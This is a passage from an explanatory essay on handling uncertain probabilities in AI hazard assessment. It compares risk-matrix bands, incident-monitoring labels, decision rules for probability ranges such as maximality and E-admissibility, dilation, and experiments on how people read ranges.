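Another approach is to make the categories so broad that most uncertainty fits inside one of them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries and includes a spreadsheet for applying them. Nearly all its likelihood levels span a factor of ten. Level 8, the highest, runs from 10% to 100%, level 7 from 1% to 10%, and level 6 from 0.1% to 1%. Wisakanto and colleagues say these broad bands replace the "grueling" work of attaching an uncertainty figure to every estimate.

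The example's likelihood range covers levels 6 and 7 exactly, so converting it to levels does not change its endpoints. A $1 billion loss falls in the second of six severity levels, which runs from $200 million to $7 billion. The framework's table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the example's risk level is 4 at the lower likelihood level and 5 at the upper.

When a team's estimates differ widely, the members compare their assumptions and try to narrow the gap. If they still disagree, under the framework they use the highest well-justified estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. The example would then have a risk level of 5, and the summary would no longer show that the likelihood could be 0.1%. A harm of this size with a likelihood of 10% to 100% also has a risk level of 5. Level 5 therefore covers expected losses from $10 million to $1,000 million,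 which still includes the price of the safeguard.

Assessors must log their evidence, their main assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong, so a determined manager could reconstruct the range from the log. But the summary report card shows only the highest risk level for each group of scenarios.

Assessors who use such bands should also round as late as possible. The example's range came from multiplying the probabilities of two steps, 10% to 50% for the capability and 1% to 20% for the attempt. If the assessor first widened each range to cover every level it touches, the capability would become 10% to 100% and the attempt 1% to 100%. The product would then be 0.1% to 100%, so rounding alone would raise the upper probability from 10% to 100%.

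### "Unclassifiable" as a result

An assessor can also decline to give a rating, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes this an official result for harms that are already happening. An analyst estimates the number of harmful events in two periods and the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. Comparing the two periods produces one of four labels. For instance, "escalating" means that harm per occasion is rising while exposure is not falling, and "mitigating" means that exposure is rising while harm per occasion is not. If the evidence cannot support either trend, the result is "unclassifiable". Under the framework, analysts should not estimate a quantity when its plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or when experts cannot agree on a range.

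Each estimate X has an uncertainty factor, u, and the analyst treats the range from X ÷ u to X × u as a 95% interval. A computer draws many random values from these ranges, and each label's initial weight is the share of draws that produce it. When the direction of a trend is doubtful, an adjustment then moves weight to "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots responded harmfully in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the total rose from 4 million to 12 million. With a u of 2 for the harm estimates and 1.5 for the exposure estimates, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, which preserves some of the uncertainty that a single label would leave out.

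They abstained on cyberattacks against large financial firms. Recorded breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. No source gave a count of failed attacks.

The example hazard has no trend to classify, because the harm has never happened and the framework requires estimates above zero. Its notation can still describe the range, since an estimate of 1% with a u of 10 gives exactly 0.1% to 10%. That range spans two orders of magnitude, which is right at the limit for abstaining. But the framework treats every estimate as lognormal, which adds a shape that the range alone does not have. Under that assumption, the mean is about 1.99% and the expected loss is $19.9 million, almost exactly the price of the safeguard.

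The label "unclassifiable" accurately reflects the evidence, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest using it to decide where to collect more data. But it discards the bounds, which can be useful. A range of 0.001% to 1% spans three orders of magnitude, so the abstention rule would apply. Yet the whole range lies below the company's break-even probability, and the company can safely reject the safeguard. A range of 1% to 4% is well within the width limit but leaves the decision open. Whether a range is too wide depends on where the break-even probability lies, which a fixed limit on width ignores.

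### Replacing likelihood with another scale

The US military's current safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, does not use likelihood to classify software, on the grounds that the probability of a single software function failing is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. Its grid for software instead has five categories based on how much control the software has. The first is for software that controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of timely intervention. The fourth is for software that only supplies information for an operator's decisions, and the fifth is for software with no effect on safety.

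The cell gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs. A loss of $1,000 million is far above the standard's $10 million threshold for a catastrophic loss. If an AI model controlled equipment on its own, its index would be 1, and the developers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and test its safety in depth. If the model only advised a person, its index would be 3, and the developers would not have to analyse its design and code.

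Engineers can place a system on this scale by reading its design, without guessing how often an event nobody has seen would occur. But the scale omits the range of 0.1% to 10%, so the company can no longer compare the hazard with the cost of the safeguard. The scale also fits AI imperfectly, because a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from learned numbers and analysing its code would reveal little.

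*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends risk matrices to companies developing advanced AI and mentions a different substitute for likelihood, the vulnerability of the system at stake. This suits deliberate attacks, where it may be easier to judge how exposed a system is than whether anyone will attack it. In the example, the company would rate how easily someone could exploit the model and leave out the 1% to 20% chance of an attempt. A hazard that almost nobody wants to cause would then look as serious as one with many willing attackers.

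### Tests of how people use these formats

Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, had healthcare professionals assess identical scenarios with an ordinary risk matrix and with a graphical method that shows uncertainty as a two-dimensional interval. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probabilities, and the ratings also varied with the respondents' occupation and their experience with infrastructure. The format thus influenced the estimates themselves as well as how people recorded them. The study doesn't show which estimates an organisation should trust, because that would require scenarios whose true frequencies are known.

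The two randomised experiments in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* concerned reading a matrix, and used the same five likelihood bands as the UK register. In the first, 1,426 people saw flood risks in one of four formats and answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks. The average scores were low and close together:

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
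| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix whose cells grow with likelihood and impact | 7.75 |
| Plain text | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, and the advantage was small. The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the axis labels. Some participants saw the categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, because each category is about five times the one before. The average score rose from 7.61 to 10.39 with the new labels. Plain text with the new labels and a separate key reached 10.91, about as high as the best matrix, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the grid.

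These results matter when drawing a range as a bar. On a scale numbered 1 to 5, the example bar seems to stretch from 1 to 4, and a reader could easily miss that its top value is a hundred times its bottom value. Labels from 1 to 125 make the spread much clearer. The researchers warn that such numbers may also make a rough assessment look precise, and they leave how a matrix should show uncertainty to future work.

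Neither study measured whether people went on to make better decisions. The flood experiments did include a question about whether a city should spend its money on making a flood less likely or less damaging. Participants leaned slightly towards reducing the damage, and the format of the matrix made no detectable difference to that choice.

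## Choosing an action when the probability is a range

A company that records the probability as a range of 0.1% to 10% still has to decide whether to buy the $20 million safeguard. Without it, the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million. With it, the cost is $20 million whatever the probability. An assessor who put a distribution over the range would compare its mean with the break-even probability of 2%. A company that keeps the range needs a decision rule instead, and the main rules lead to different choices here.

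### Rules that choose one option

Under the worst-case rule, the company compares the highest expected loss of each option, which is $100 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it, so it buys the safeguard. This rule uses the worst probability in the range. An older rule from the statistician Abraham Wald uses the worst outcome instead, and a company that followed it would pay up to $1,000 million to prevent the harm, however improbable it was. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out that the two rules give the same result under complete ignorance, when the upper probability is 100%.

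Under the best-case rule, the company compares the lowest expected loss for each option, which is $1 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it. It therefore chooses not to use the safeguard.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mix of the two extremes. If w is the weight on the worst case, going without the safeguard scores

100w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + 99w

This exceeds 20 when w is above 19 ÷ 99, or about 0.19, so the company buys unless it puts more than about 81% of the weight on the best case. The company chooses w based on how cautious it wants to be, because evidence about the hazard can't determine it.

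Minimax regret comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In the version for ranges, an option's regret at a given probability is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best option. If the probability is 10%, going without the safeguard has an expected loss of $100 million, compared with $20 million for buying it, so the regret is $80 million. If the probability is 0.1%, buying costs $20 million, compared with an expected loss of $1 million without the safeguard, so the regret is $19 million. The company buys the safeguard because that option has the smaller maximum regret.

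Bradley's *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* gives an example in which minimax regret and Wald's rule lead to different choices. You can have £2 for certain, or a ticket that pays £100 if some event happens and £1 if it doesn't, and you know nothing about the event. You would choose the £2 under Wald's rule but the ticket under minimax regret, because taking the ticket can leave you at most £1 worse off than taking the £2, while refusing it can leave you £98 worse off.

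In the running example, the rules lead to different decisions as the price of the safeguard rises. The table gives the highest price a company would pay for it under each rule.

| Rule | Highest price | Equivalent single probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | $100 million | 10% |
| Hurwicz, with weight w on the worst case | $1 million + w × $99 million | 0.1% + w × 9.9% |
| Minimax regret | $50.5 million | 5.05% |
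| Best-case | $1 million | 0.1% |

For a simple choice between buying and not buying, each of these rules is equivalent to using one point in the range. Minimax regret uses the midpoint, the same 5.05% that Smets's pignistic transformation gave. This supports the sceptical view that a range only postpones the choice of a number. However, reporting a range moves that choice from the assessor to the company, which can set its degree of caution openly and apply it to every hazard.

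### Rules that can permit several options

Other rules reject bad options and may leave more than one. Under interval dominance, the company rejects an option if its lowest expected loss is higher than another option's highest. Under maximality, which Walley favoured, it rejects an option if a single alternative has a lower expected loss at every probability in the range. Under E-admissibility, which Good and Levi favoured, it keeps an option only if that option has the lowest expected loss at some probability in the range.

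All three rules permit the company to buy the safeguard or go without it, because the two options' ranges of expected loss overlap and neither option is better at every probability in the range. Going without is better if the probability is below 2%, and buying is better if it is above 2%.

Suppose the company can also choose a half-measure that costs $11 million and halves the probability of the harm. If the original probability is p, the expected loss with the half-measure is 11 + 500p million dollars.

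| Probability of harm | No safeguard | Half-measure | Full safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $11.5 million | $20 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $16 million | $20 million |
| 2% | $20 million | $21 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $36 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $61 million | $20 million |

The half-measure beats having no safeguard only above 2.2%, and it beats the full safeguard only below 1.8%. No probability meets both conditions, so the half-measure is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because no single alternative beats it across the whole range. Having no safeguard is worse than the half-measure at 10%, and the full safeguard is worse than it at 0.1%.

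An argument from Troffaes suggests that E-admissibility gives the better answer here. If the company tossed a fair coin to decide between the full safeguard and none, its expected loss would be 10 + 500p, which is $1 million less than the half-measure's at every probability. Few boards would decide on a safeguard by coin toss, but a company with two similar products could avoid the toss by fully protecting one and leaving the other alone. This would cost $2 million less than applying the half-measure to both, with the same expected harm. If the half-measure cost $9 million, it would be the best option for probabilities between 1.8% and 2.2%, and E-admissibility would permit it.

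Troffaes compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Expected gain | Rules that permit or pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | The same three, and the best-case rule |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
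| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality, and the worst-case rule |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance permits bet 6 because its range of expected gains overlaps the others, although bet 1 has a higher expected gain at every probability in the range. The worst-case rule picks bet 5, which guarantees 2.35. But choosing bet 2 with a 20% chance and bet 3 with an 80% chance gives an expected gain of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias. At every probability, then, bet 2 or bet 3 has a higher expected gain than bet 5, so E-admissibility excludes bet 5.

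Troffaes proves that this nesting holds in general. Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. The best-case rule always picks an E-admissible option, while the worst-case rule always picks a maximal option, which may not be E-admissible. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility agree.

Minimax regret can also pick an option that is never best. If the full safeguard cost $50 million and the half-measure $26 million, the half-measure's maximum regret would be $26 million, against $49 million for the full safeguard and $50 million for none. Yet at any single probability, one of the other two options would be cheaper. A manager might still like the half-measure because it limits how much worse the company's choice can be than the best one. Robust decision making, in which planners look for options that do tolerably well in many different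 futures, has a similar appeal.

A manager can apply interval dominance to a register that lists only the lowest and highest expected loss of each option. With ten options, it needs 20 figures, while maximality needs up to 90 comparisons between pairs of options. But interval dominance permits the company to turn down the earlier free measure that halves the probability of the harm, because the ranges of expected loss with and without the measure overlap. Maximality rules that out, since the measure is better at every probability. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first screen before a stricter rule.

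### When the range matters

For a safeguard that costs c and completely prevents a harm that would cost L, the break-even probability is c ÷ L. If the whole range lies above it, buying has the lower expected loss under every distribution in the credal set, so every rule that uses the range favors buying. If the whole range lies below it, those rules all favor not buying. They can disagree only if the break-even probability lies inside the range. Wald's rule ignores probabilities and favors buying at any price up to L.

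| Price of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Position relative to 0.1% to 10% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.05% | Below the range | Buy, under every rule |
| $20 million | 2% | Inside the range | Depends on the rule |
| $200 million | 20% | Above the range | Don't buy, under every rule except Wald's |

At $0.5 million or $200 million, the company doesn't need to narrow the range or choose among the rules that use it. The decision would be the same whether the upper probability were 10% or 15%.

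If the cost of the harm is also uncertain, the break-even probability becomes a range. For a harm that would cost $500 million to $2,000 million, the $20 million safeguard breaks even at a probability between 1% and 4%. The decision is clear if the estimated probability range lies entirely below 1% or entirely above 4%.

Reporting a range changes the decision only if the range contains the break-even probability of 2% and the company's decision rule leads to a different choice than the single matrix category would. If the assessor had entered 5% to 25% in the matrix, the company would have bought the safeguard, as it would under the worst-case rule. If the assessor had entered 0.2% to 1%, the company would not have bought it, and reporting the range under the worst-case rule would reverse that decision.

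### The value of narrowing the range

Evidence settles the decision if it moves the whole range to one side of 2%. Lowering the upper end from 10% to 2% means cutting the odds of harm from 1:9 to 1:49, which takes a reassuring test result that is at least 49 ÷ 9, or about 5.4, times as likely if the harm will not happen as if it will. Raising the lower end from 0.1% to 2% takes an alarming result that is at least 999 ÷ 49, or about 20.4, times as likely if the harm will happen as if it will not. In this example, clearing the model therefore takes weaker evidence than showing that the safeguard is necessary.

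The company's rule also determines which results can change its decision. Under the worst-case rule, the company already plans to buy the safeguard, so only a strongly reassuring result would change that. This gives a developer who wants to save $20 million a reason to test thoroughly. Under the best-case rule, the company goes without the safeguard until someone raises the lower end of the range past 2%, so whoever wants the safeguard has to find the evidence. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, as under the worst-case rule, the people who want to do without the safeguard have to find the evidence.

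An invented test shows how much evidence could be worth. Suppose it raises an alarm in 95% of cases in which the harm would happen and in 4% of cases in which it would not. After an alarm the range becomes about 2.3% to 73%, and after a clear result it becomes about 0.005% to 0.6%. Either way it no longer includes 2%, so the company buys after an alarm and goes without after a clear result. It pays $20 million whenever the alarm sounds and suffers the harm when the test misses it, so its expected loss in millions of dollars is

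20 × (0.04 + 0.91p) + 1,000 × 0.05p = 0.8 + 68.2p

| Probability of harm | Lowest expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $0.87 million | $0.13 million |
| 2% | $20 million | $2.16 million | $17.84 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $7.62 million | $12.38 million |

The test, which would narrow the range of probabilities, saves money at every probability, but the amount varies by a factor of more than 100. A company that follows the worst-case rule would pay up to $12.38 million for the test, because it lowers the company's highest expected loss from $20 million to $7.62 million. Under the best-case rule, the company would pay at most $0.13 million. The test saves the most when the probability is near 2%, where the company is least sure which choice is right.

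I.J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never worsens the expected result for someone with a single probability distribution. If the evidence cannot change her choice, she loses nothing, and if it can, she switches only when another option looks better. Ranges weaken this guarantee, as the dilation cases below show.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no acceptable rule for ranges exists, and therefore that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on, for example, whether it will rain tomorrow:

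| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Suppose someone offers you bet A and then immediately offers you bet B. You know this in advance, you learn nothing about the weather in between, and you care only about money. Refusing both bets is a mistake, because accepting both would give you $5 for certain. A person with a single probability never makes this mistake, since bet A is attractive if the probability of rain is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%. But if your range is 10% to 80%, maximality and E-admissibility permit you to refuse bet A, because the probability might be 70%, and then to refuse bet B, because it might be 20%.

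Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, but then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. If your evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, it is hard to see how it justifies an exact price. You could let your range narrow to fit each choice you make, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. You could refuse A while planning to accept B, but Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep to a plan. You could judge the two refusals as a sequence, but he argues that the payoffs of B are the same whether or not you were offered A first.

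In a later correction, Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the worst-case rule escapes the argument. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the reasoning:

| Earlier choice | Lowest expected gain if you accept B | Lowest expected gain if you refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused A | −$7.50 | $0 |

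Under the worst-case rule, you accept B if you have accepted A and refuse B if you have refused A. Because you can predict this before you answer the first offer, you are choosing between both bets, which give $5, and neither, which gives nothing, so you accept A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has shown that every promising rule for ranges fails.

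This escape isn't available under maximality or E-admissibility, because they permit either answer to B and you can't predict which you will give. Mahtani argues more generally that anyone with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, which threatens every reply that relies on predicting your own later choices.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend the permissive rules. They argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that a reasonable rule may permit someone to refuse both bets as long as it doesn't require her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that Elga's reasoning would imply that all goods must have exact exchange rates, since a person who can't rank two very different goods can also make a series of choices that leaves her worse off. Few people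 accept that conclusion. Levi had accepted this consequence of the permissive rules for bets years before, and saw no obligation to use the same distribution in two separate decisions.

Maximality and E-admissibility can, however, permit a company's managers to make decisions that together waste money. Suppose a company has two products with the same unknown probability of causing a $1,000 million harm, still between 0.1% and 10%. One manager buys a $30 million safeguard for the first product, and another refuses a $10 million safeguard for the second. The break-even probabilities are 3% and 1%, both inside the range, so both rules permit each decision. But no single probability justifies both, because the purchase makes sense only above 3% and the refusal only below 1%. Swapping the two decisions would have lowered the company's expected cost by $20 million whatever the probability was.

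The company can avoid this waste by treating the two purchases as one decision. Maximality then rules out buying only the expensive safeguard, because buying only the cheap one is better at every probability. Elga's objection to plans is weaker here than for a lone gambler, because companies have ordinary reasons to follow a policy, such as keeping their departments from working against each other. The permissive rules are therefore most dangerous when separate committees decide on related hazards one at a time.

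### Evidence that widens a range

Evidence can also widen a range. In the earlier example, an alarming test result changed the range from 0.1%–10% to 0.5%–36%, though a different result would have narrowed it. Dilation is stranger because the range widens whatever the result. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, define it as the original range lying strictly inside the new one for every possible outcome of an experiment.

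Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns that each hold ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly 50%, since any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other. If you then learn which urn the marble came from, the probability widens to a range from 0% to 100%, whichever urn it was, because you don't know what that urn contains.

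Suppose you can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before you learn which urn it was, the expected gain is 1. Afterwards it is anywhere from −1 to 3, so under the worst-case rule you would refuse the bet and gain nothing. If you foresee this, you will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it was. Elga still makes this complaint against the worst-case rule.

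Something similar could happen to an AI company. Suppose it knows that 1% of its chatbot's conversations contain a harmful reply, which costs $1,000 if nobody catches it. A human check costs $15 and always catches it, so checking is worthwhile only when the probability of a harmful reply is above 1.5%, and the company checks nothing. Half the conversations come from a phone app and half from a website, but the company has no idea how the harmful replies divide between them, so the rate in either channel could be anywhere from 0% to 2%. Once a reviewer learns that a conversation came from the app, its worst-case expected loss is $20, so under the worst-case rule the reviewer should check it. The same is true for the website. The company would spend $15 on every conversation instead of losing an average of $10.

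Judged by any single distribution in the credal set, learning the channel is the better choice, as Good's proof requires. Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by comparing the credal set to a committee. One member thinks that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another thinks they are all in the second. Each would want the evidence if she alone could decide afterwards. But under the worst-case rule the committee will refuse the bet whichever urn it turns out to be. The members can all foresee this, so they all prefer not to know.

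Maximality does better. Bradley and Steele prove that it never requires anyone to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits them to pay to avoid it. They accept this weaker guarantee and argue that no plausible rule for ranges offers a stronger one. It seems tolerable for a hazard assessment, since a company that is free to gather evidence will usually have other reasons to do so.

Another response is to change how people update their ranges. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* (2016), Bradley and Steele examine this idea and the idea of excluding the credal sets that dilate, but they argue that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the usual way of updating. Bradley likewise considers dilation an oddity that users of imprecise probabilities must learn to live with.

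Knowing more about how the events are connected can prevent dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that dilation cannot occur if you know the event is independent of what you are about to learn. If the chatbot company knew that harmful replies were equally common in the app and on the website, the probability would stay at 1% after the reviewer learned the channel. If it doesn't know this, it could count harmful replies separately for each channel, or compare whole policies before any reviewer learns a channel. "Never check" has an expected loss of exactly $10 per conversation, the lowest worst case of any available policy. The company then has to keep to that policy when a reviewer sees an app conversation and wants to check it.

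### Habit and extreme estimates

When a rule permits both buying and not buying, the choice has to rest on something else. Critics say that this leaves decision-makers unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that imprecise probability is partly meant to represent options that nobody can rank. Bradley argues that under severe uncertainty, rationality may only be able to rule options out, and that the choice among the remaining options has to depend on context.

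This is a reasonable account of rationality, but in a company the context that settles the choice is often habit. Going without a safeguard usually requires no budget or signature, so a company may default to it whenever a rule permits both options. A manager could then truthfully write that the analysis permitted the decision, even though the company would have done the same without any analysis.

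A second rule can break the tie. Levi's approach applies E-admissibility first and then allows further conditions that reflect the decision-maker's values. With the original three options, E-admissibility removes the $11 million half-measure, and the worst-case rule then selects the full safeguard over none. Choosing the second rule again means choosing how cautious to be, but the company can do so before anyone knows which safeguard the rule will select.

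The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, because the choice depends on the most pessimistic distribution in the set. Suppose nearly all the experts put the probability of the harm between 0.1% and 1.5%, all below the break-even probability, and one expert says 10%. The company then buys the safeguard because of that one expert. If she says 30% instead, the most it would pay rises from $100 million to $300 million, even though the other experts' estimates are unchanged. Under maximality or E-admissibility, her estimate only adds buying to the list of permitted options. The best-case rule gives the same power to the most optimistic expert.

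Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed scoring how reliable each distribution is and applying the worst-case rule only to those that are reliable enough. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach using training data. Its predictors output a credal set for each case and then apply a version of the worst-case rule. A distribution enters the set if it fits similar training examples nearly as well as the best-fitting distribution, and a parameter sets how close the fit must be. At the strictest setting, the set contains only the best-fitting distribution. As the setting loosens, the set grows toward including every possible distribution, and the rule approaches Wald's. In the paper's experiments, the method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and gave up little average performance.

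With such a cut-off, one outlier can no longer determine the decision alone, but the decision may depend heavily on where the cut-off lies. Löhr and colleagues can rank distributions by how well they fit thousands of examples. For a harm that has never happened, the company may have only tests that found no harm, and these can discredit a high estimate only if they resemble real use. If the only remaining reason to exclude the expert who says 10% is that her colleagues disagree with her, excluding her is a judgement about whom to believe, and that judgement determines whether the company spends the $20 million.

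## How people respond to ranges in experiments

Decision rules for ranges assume that a manager reads "0.1% to 10%" as the assessor meant it. Experiments can check this, but they measure different things. Some test whether people trust and understand a figure given with a range, others collect opinions about a forecast, and a few record choices that cost participants money. A board could trust and understand a range and still ignore it when voting.

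### Trust in a figure with a range

Some assessors avoid ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments, with 4,249 participants in total, that tested this fear. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

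The table pools the four experiments. Each effect is the difference from the group that saw no uncertainty, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Effect of adding a numerical range | Effect of adding a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
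| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Adding a range to a number barely reduced trust in it, while adding a vague caveat clearly did. A field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website had a similar result for ranges. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone did, but trusted it about as much.

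Those figures describe the present, but a hazard rating is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) covers both. In 12 countries, 10,519 people read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A UK study with 2,309 people included a forecast of 591 deaths a day, which some readers saw with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust, but it didn't make the figure seem significantly more uncertain either. Readers may tolerate ranges partly because many hardly take them in.

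Two findings from van der Bles and colleagues are a concern for an assessor who reports only a range, such as "0.1% to 10%". In one experiment, a range printed beside a best estimate did not significantly reduce trust, but a range without a best estimate did, with an effect of about 0.35. Imprecise probability often leaves out the best estimate on purpose. In another experiment, participants found the number about equally uncertain when the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range. The researchers suggest that participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A manager might likewise notice that a hazard is uncertain without noticing how uncertain it is.

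The evidence is also mixed on whether ranges seem honest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. Kerr and colleagues mention an earlier Covid-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths said they trusted scientists less than people who saw one number did.

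### What readers take the words and numbers to mean

Understanding is a separate problem from trust. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, sentences about climate change that used the IPCC's likelihood terms, and asked them to estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw a numerical range next to each term.

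In IPCC reports, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%, but readers who saw the term without a range in the sentence gave it a median estimate of 33%. When the sentence included the range, the median fell to 17%, which was still above the range. Across the four main terms, including the ranges reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Giving readers only a table of definitions helped much less. About half the readers gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%, whether or not they could consult the table. One of the three sentences with this term contained a double negative, which may have confused some readers.

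Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, later repeated the comparison in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. The share of estimates for "very unlikely" that matched the IPCC's definition rose from about 16% to about 32% when the range appeared alongside the words, so about two-thirds still did not match.

If the company's manager saw the running example's hazard described as "very unlikely" and read the term as the median volunteer did, she would estimate the expected loss at $330 million, or at $170 million if "less than 10%" were printed beside it. Both figures are above $100 million, the highest the evidence supports, and the misreading would lead her to buy the $20 million safeguard.

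Readers do respond to numbers when the question requires them to. When Budescu and colleagues replaced the IPCC's range for "very unlikely" with one five percentage points wide, readers' own ranges for the term narrowed from 20 points to 12. The finding that width made little difference came from a different measure, so the two results need not conflict. A person may feel equally unsure about a wide and a narrow range but still reflect the difference in width when asked for numbers.

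### Reading a preferred answer into the range

A range alone doesn't show how likely each value inside it is, so readers may make their own assumptions. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people saw a range and chose the distribution they thought it represented. They split fairly evenly between "all values equally likely" and "middle values more likely", and more numerate people tended to choose the second. A few thought the extremes were the most likely.

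How people interpret a range can depend on what they want to believe. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which readers' motivations and worldviews affected the distribution they saw behind a range. Numeracy and fluid intelligence did not account for the effect, so a board of clever people is probably susceptible too. In the van der Bles experiments, by contrast, people's attitudes to immigration did not change how a range affected their trust in migration figures. The two findings are compatible because people with opposing views can trust the same range but interpret it differently.

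In the running example, the distribution that a reader assumes within the range could decide whether the company buys the safeguard, because it can put the mean above or below the break-even probability. The assessor's range allows a manager who wants to save the money to assume that most of the weight is near the bottom, and a colleague who wants the safeguard to assume that the weight is spread evenly.

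Dieckmann and colleagues found that the effect weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear, which they did with a graph, according to the food safety guidance. A graph suits a range with a known distribution, which lower and upper probabilities don't have. For these, the assessor could instead state in words that the evidence does not favour any part of the range, or show the expected loss under several possible distributions. Those studies did not test whether either approach would work as well as a graph.

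### Ellsberg's urns

Economists have studied unknown probabilities mainly through a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw a red ball. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it if the prize is for black instead.

No single probability explains both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. A range explains both choices. If the chance of red in the second urn is anywhere from 0% to 100%, the lowest expected prize there is $0 for either colour, compared with $50 from the first urn, so a person who follows the worst-case rule would choose the first urn both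 times, as most people do. This dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

The economists Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris and found that they, like students, were generally averse to ambiguity.

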